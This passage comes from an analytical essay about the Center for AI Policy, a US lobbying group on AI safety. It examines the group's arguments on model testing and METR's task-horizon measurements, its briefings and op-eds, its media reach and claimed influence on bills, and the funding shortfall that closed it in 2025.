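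The three-week figure applies only to models that pass. Wilson wanted companies to release a model only if it passed or if they had dealt with the risks, so a developer whose model failed could lose months. A test has to delay some releases to protect anyone, but CAIP said much less about the burden of failing the test than about the burden of taking it.

The growth premise is weaker than the military one, because Wilson's evidence doesn't show whether compulsory tests would lead more businesses to use AI. She cited surveys in which 39% of Americans said they would trust AI at work and 96% said that principles of trustworthy AI mattered for trust. She also compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on safety testing. The military premise is supported by the fact that agencies were already getting AI models through private partnerships.

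After presenting these findings, CAIP recommended that Congress, if it wanted to beat China, admit more skilled immigrants, train business users, help specialized military suppliers through government contracting and pursue careful diplomacy. These proposals do not follow from the low cost of testing, but they were useful in meetings because they gave staffers worried about China an alternative to leaving AI unregulated.

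The argument did not persuade the White House, whose 2025 AI Action Plan was titled "Winning the Race" and called for removing barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson 2026). In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race altogether. CAIP also had reservations about the idea, but it was probably right to argue on its opponents' terms for congressional readers.

### How fast AI was improving

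CAIP's case for urgency drew on Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. CAIP was early to notice METR's chart of AI progress, in March 2025. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) later reported that no other AI data had caught the public's attention in quite the same way.

The Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025) explains the method. Researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then give AI systems the same or similar tasks. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In all, 140 professionals spent more than 1,500 hours on the tasks. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

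CAIP reasoned that if the trend continued, within five years AI systems could carry out software projects that took experts weeks or months. The arithmetic is correct, since five years contain between eight and nine doublings, which would turn one hour into roughly 380 hours, or more than nine working weeks. CAIP also argued that systems able to do longer tasks alone could cause more damage if someone misused them or they pursued the wrong goals. It concluded from both points that safeguards should not be delayed.

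Critics objected that software is a narrow and tidy part of human work. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a Substack post by foxphilip, described this objection but noted that METR had since found exponential patterns in mathematics, science, computer use and autonomous driving. CAIP had mentioned METR's warning that unclear goals and complicated coordination could make real work harder for AI. Green-Lowe had also argued more generally, in November 2024, that even slower progress would be fast enough to disrupt American society.

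CAIP had said that risks would rise once AI could handle four-hour tasks, and rise further at twelve hours. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* later reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, or two working days, though METR warned that measurements at that level were noisy. That is well short of the weeks or months that CAIP projected for 2030.

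The second premise needs separate evidence, because METR's horizon measures what a system can do half the time, not how much harm it will cause or how reliably it works unsupervised. CAIP supported the premise with hypothetical cases, such as an AI system that finds and exploits security flaws without anyone noticing. It then called for "proactive governance and robust safeguards" without naming a bill, which was a missed opportunity for a lobbying group that had one.

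### Reports for the briefing room

According to its research page, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote reports on particular issues to accompany its expert panels. The reports were meant to give attendees an overview of the issue and some possible policies.

CAIP wrote about subjects that congressional offices already handled. It held a Hill briefing on education in September 2024 and posted its education report at the same time. Its report on AI and music came out on November 14, six days before the music briefing, and the op-ed about musicians followed on January 2, 2025. Reports on cybersecurity and on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) came out in April and May.

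According to Green-Lowe, the panels were mainly a way to meet staffers who would otherwise never have heard of CAIP. He invited well-credentialed speakers who disagreed with one another, and he believed that a close look at almost any use of AI would reveal some of its dangers. That seems more likely for cybersecurity and agents than for music, since a staffer could attend a discussion of copyright and royalties without learning anything about dangers such as bioweapons.

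The approach also shaped what CAIP studied. Six of the 17 reports on its research page deal with music, education, misinformation, jobs or privacy, which have little direct connection with the disasters CAIP existed to prevent. These six make more sense as a way to get meetings than as research into catastrophic risk.

### Horror films, Sam Altman and the Trump appointees

The opinion posts connected AI to even more distant topics. According to the Center for AI Policy, its posts for Halloween week in 2024 included one on five horror-film tropes that explain trends in AI and another blaming AI-powered sports betting for "emotional despair and financial ruin". Before the 2025 Super Bowl, Green-Lowe presented AI-themed advertisements as a first step toward "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human control, which he considered one of the gravest dangers. Starting with football commercials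 made the argument memorable but made the danger look smaller.

CAIP was much harsher about OpenAI's chief executive. Its *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) endorsed an opinion piece by the journalist Robert Wright and quoted Paul Graham, Altman's former mentor, on Altman's talent for "getting powerful". Wright had made a similar case in Nonzero's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor*, arguing that Altman's power was more worrying than his wealth.

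CAIP went further and claimed to know Altman's motives. It wrote that once he had money from Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, he "could stop pretending to care about safety". This fits poorly with the article's own chronology, in which Altman's interest faded after Musk left, yet he impressed Congress with calls for regulation years later, in 2023. CAIP's best evidence was about conduct. It said that OpenAI had increased its lobbying and that Altman had moved from asking for safety rules to asking for subsidies.

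Later reporting gave some support to CAIP's view of Altman's ambition. Mother Jones (2026) described an investigation in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than 100 people, most of whom saw in him an unrelenting drive for power. But Sue Yoon, a former board member, said he was not a typical "Machiavellian villain" and could convince himself of his own changing sales pitches, in which case he may not have been pretending.

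The attack also fits poorly with CAIP's main argument, because focusing on Altman's character suggests that he alone is the problem. If competition pushes every company to neglect safety, a kinder chief executive would face the same pressure and Congress would still need to act.

CAIP was far gentler with people who held office or were about to. In December 2024 it said it looked forward to working with David Sacks, Trump's choice to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy. Later that month it welcomed Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan to White House technology posts in similar terms. But in February 2025, after the administration took office, CAIP called reported plans for mass layoffs at the AI Safety Institute an alarming threat.

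The politeness was sensible, since CAIP needed meetings with the administration but not with Altman. Keeping a consistent tone toward Congress was harder. On December 17, CAIP praised the House task force's "landmark" report. Three weeks later, Green-Lowe's op-ed in The Hill was headlined "How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety". Nine days after that, the Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) recommended that the task force continue. A patient reader could reconcile all three, because Congress can produce a good study and still pass no law. But the staffers who had worked on the report were among the people CAIP most needed to persuade, and they had reason to wonder which view CAIP would take at the next meeting.

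## Reach, influence and the dispute over their value

CAIP could count what it published (output), but it knew much less about who read the material (reach) and hardly anything about what changed as a result (influence). People who argued about the group's value in 2025 often conflated the three. Green-Lowe's tally of roughly 235 items measures output, not whether any staffer read them.

### Who saw it

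In his May 2025 appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that the newsletter went to over 2,000 followers. When a critic of the appeal asked what the communications team did, he answered that it sent the newsletter to 1,400 subscribers and also posted it on LinkedIn and X. The larger figure probably includes followers on those sites, so 1,400 is the better estimate of how many people received it by email. He did not say how many subscribers worked in Congress.

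By spring 2026, Transformer had over 11,000 subscribers, about eight times as many as CAIP's 1,400. The comparison is a little unfair, because Transformer is a news publication with its own reporters and its figure comes from a year later. A lobbying group also needs the right readers more than it needs a lot of them, so the value of CAIP's list depended largely on how many subscribers were congressional staffers.

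Substack likes don't show how many people read *AI Policy Weekly*, and an issue with none could have had hundreds of readers. A weekly edition of *Transformer* from March 2026 had 17 likes, fewer than two per thousand subscribers. People can read an issue in their inbox without visiting the site, and staffers have good reason not to publicly like a lobbying group's posts.

Another group, the AI Policy Institute, later wrote for the same audience. Its *Your day in AI policy starts here* announced a free weekday email for Hill staffers, reporters and others that opens with a summary readable in under a minute. The institute quoted two grateful reporters but gave no audience figure. If Green-Lowe was right about how little time staffers have, a summary that short probably suits them better than CAIP's three long stories a week.

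The best evidence that CAIP reached Congress comes from its events. According to the former colleague, over 150 staffers attended its eight congressional briefings, an average of about 19 each, though some may have attended more than once. In February 2025, 14 university teams demonstrated AI risks on Capitol Hill, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour looking at the exhibits. For comparison, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* reports that over 100 stakeholders and policymakers, including several members of Congress, attended that group's Washington launch in July 2024.

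CAIP handed out its research reports at the briefings, so some staffers certainly received them. Whether they read them is another matter.

### Being quoted

The Center for AI Policy had 46 pieces of earned media. Its own selection of these includes a New York Times article on AI companies lobbying for fewer rules and a Politico article on fears of superintelligence.

A Fortune article shows how the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) got into the news. In February 2025, reporters learned that the Trump administration planned to dismiss about 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the AI Safety Institute. CAIP published *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) on February 19. The next day, Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) used all or part of five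 sentences from it and quoted two other advocates more briefly. Meyer left out CAIP's appeal to Elon Musk, whose cost-cutting team was behind many of the government's layoffs.

This was a success for the press operation, but readers of the article would have learned what CAIP thought of the layoffs and nothing about audits, permits or whistleblowers. Green-Lowe's theory was that press coverage helped CAIP get meetings, and the article could still do that if a staffer remembered the name when CAIP asked for one.

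Other appearances were less substantial. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* quoted CAIP's press release on the House task force report alongside seven other commentators, including the marketing chief of a parenting app, and repeated CAIP's description of itself as a nonpartisan research organization. In Green-Lowe's total, a couple of sentences like these count as much as a television interview.

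### What CAIP said it had changed

Green-Lowe's strongest claim of influence is that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. The edits would have strengthened a safety office, kept safety officials financially independent and given new powers to an agency able to use them. He would not name the offices because naming them would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

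If the claim is true, private work probably deserves most of the credit. In an earlier funding appeal, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) said that offices had invited it to discuss their bills and suggest changes. The model bill may have helped earn those invitations, because it showed that CAIP's staff could draft legislation. The podcast and the post about Super Bowl advertisements probably contributed little.

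CAIP's written work had a clearer role in its endorsements. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted its support in their press releases. The House science committee also linked to its endorsements of several bills. Sponsors want such quotations, though being quoted shows only that a group is respectable enough to quote. The former colleague cited research finding that bills with more endorsements tend to attract more co-sponsors. An endorsement should matter most when a bill has no others, and Green-Lowe said CAIP was the only listed endorser of a bill on screening synthetic DNA orders.

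The claim about Representative Tom Kean, Jr., a New Jersey Republican, is weaker. On October 30, 2024, the Center for AI Policy (2024) endorsed him after he answered its candidate questionnaire. Six weeks later he wrote to the heads of major AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the questionnaire's language.

The questionnaire could have given Kean the idea, and the timing fits, but he had other reasons to write. The Office of Congressman Tom Kean, Jr.'s *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (2024) cites an alleged leak of Google's trade secrets to Chinese companies, a hacker's access to OpenAI's systems and Chinese firms' use of Meta's models, and does not mention CAIP. In his answers to the questionnaire, Kean had already called for security audits and warned about Chinese theft of intellectual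 property, so he may have held these views before CAIP asked. CAIP's announcement quotes his answer without the question, so readers cannot tell whether the question suggested it.

CAIP itself might have struggled to separate the effects of its publishing from those of its lobbying, because some of the same people did both. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists Kraus, the newsletter's author, as a lobbyist on the AI Labeling Act. A staffer could have come to trust him through a meeting, his newsletter or one of the panels he organized.

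Evidence also suggests that CAIP changed few minds among senior members of Congress. Green-Lowe conceded that Congress's two major AI reports did not reflect the views of the members and staff who took catastrophic risk seriously. Representative Ted Lieu had called himself "freaked out" by frontier AI in 2023, but by 2024, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop. CAIP was also badly outspent. By Green-Lowe's figures, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, about 15 times CAIP's minimum annual budget.

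### Whether the press became kinder

Green-Lowe also claimed that CAIP had changed how journalists wrote about AI safety groups. He said journalists had once treated such groups as naive or corrupt projects of self-interested billionaires and now portrayed them as "the heroes who are looking out for the public interest".

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Early in 2024, he reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIP and the Center for AI Safety had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023, with money from organizations close to the AI industry. Critics told him that talk of extinction was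 a smokescreen that would hurt smaller companies and distract from job losses and discrimination.

The Fortune and Fox News articles do not mention CAIP's funding, which partly supports Green-Lowe. But Bordelon was investigating who paid for AI lobbying, while the later reporters wanted reactions to the day's news. Reporters seeking a quick quotation rarely look into a group's donors, so the difference may come from the kind of article. Politico was still raising the subject in October 2024, when a story that the Center for AI Policy's *Politico* (2024) excerpts called CAIP "a nonprofit with ties to the effective altruism movement".

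The suspicion also outlasted CAIP. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a later New York Post story on the billions a donor network had allegedly spent. CAIP may well have won over individual journalists, but the broader claim looks wrong.

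### What happened to the bills

CAIP helped edit three bills, none of which passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which is a fair explanation, since that Congress passed very little legislation.

In late 2024, the Center for AI Policy organized a letter, signed by twelve organizations, that urged congressional leaders to pass AI bills already through committee. FGS Global (2024), a consultancy, expected two of the main bills, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, to run out of time and need reintroduction, since bills that haven't passed when a Congress ends have to start again.

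Kraus listed eight unpassed bills in the last regular newsletter. At least one, on AI whistleblowers, was only a few weeks old, so the fact that it had not yet passed shows little.

It is harder to establish what became of all eight bills by late 2026, partly because Congress often folds small bills into larger ones such as the annual defense act. One of the eight, the Chip Security Act, was meant to help enforce chip export controls, and that idea was still under consideration. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, published in July 2026, Hashim expected the Senate's defense bill to include measures for the same purpose. By then CAIP had been closed for a year, and many others also wanted such measures. Prospects for broader legislation appeared poor, judging by the title of Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

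The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm reported a more concrete result than CAIP did. It said it had successfully pressed for $10 million for the AI Safety Institute through a bipartisan congressional letter. This success was also self-reported, but the request was small and had a definite outcome. CAIP chose much harder goals, so it had much less to show donors.

### Why the money ran out

In May 2025 CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, and had about $150,000 left. Raising money had been easy in 2024. Green-Lowe said that several donors had promised six-figure sums after a half-hour call, and that finding a good employee took 80 times as long as raising that person's salary. He hired staff on that basis, but funding fell by more than half in 2025.

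He said the refusals had surprised him. The shortage was less surprising, because CAIP had warned in an earlier appeal that its money might last only through the first quarter of 2025.

Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several other donors declined to fund CAIP. Green-Lowe said none of them gave him a specific criticism. Some told him that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

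Green-Lowe thought the donors were undervaluing advocacy as a whole. One donor had described estimating how much good a group's preferred laws would do and how close those laws had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's preferred laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do far more good if they did. He accepted that CAIP would most likely fail but thought the stakes justified trying.

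His former colleague estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. The colleague was 90% confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding, and someone familiar with that funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, or around $20 million a year. Part of the imbalance is due to the law, which bars many foundations from giving to a 501(c)(4). The colleague also noted that the big funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and suspected that they favored work they understood.

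If those estimates are roughly right, it seems odd to spend so little on getting ideas into law. But a donor could accept the whole argument for advocacy and still prefer to fund another organization, so it doesn't follow that CAIP should have had the money.

One forum commenter objected that anyone who rescues a group that every major funder has rejected is likely to be making a bad bet, because funders usually know things the public does not and have strong reasons to keep their criticisms private. The commenter argued that outsiders cannot tell whether a lobbying group has offended people or is crowding out better ones. The commenter also noted that other advocacy groups were not in such serious trouble, which counts against the theory that donors simply disliked advocacy.

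Green-Lowe agreed that these were good criteria. He said that if a funder had told him whom CAIP had offended, or why its proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted the judgment. His complaint is reasonable. A funder's private reasons for a refusal may be sound, but nobody can correct mistakes in them, and the rejected group cannot use them to improve.

Another commenter thought CAIP had neglected potential donors, since few of its staff had ever posted on the forum and it was now asking for $1.6 million through a new forum account. Green-Lowe pointed to the newsletter, a detailed annual report, public events and a 15-page estimate of CAIP's impact that he had sent the commenter in 2024. He conceded that CAIP should perhaps have posted earlier, and the commenter conceded that the criticism might have been too harsh. CAIP published more than two items a week for people who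 might act on its proposals, but it seldom wrote in the places where its smaller donors talked to one another.

Commenters suggested other causes. Larsen, the co-founder whom many donors knew, had left in spring 2024. Green-Lowe said he left because political change was harder than he had expected and his skills lay elsewhere. Someone who worked in government relations suggested that coverage like Politico's could have worried high-profile donors, but did not know whether it had affected any of CAIP's. Others suspected that funders' ties to AI companies played a part, though Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had backed CAIP.

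The former colleague's account is the most useful because it includes admissions that a fundraiser would leave out. According to the colleague, CAIP hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about direction, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members. After talking to people who knew the funders, the colleague blamed CAIP's own mistakes more than before. The colleague said "we don't really know" whether the work made a difference.

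Some readers responded to the appeal. One, who had rated CAIP highly the year before, thought about it overnight and gave $10,000, enough to run the organization for about two days. CAIP closed at the end of May. Before leaving, the colleague compiled its internal documents for anyone who wanted to try again.
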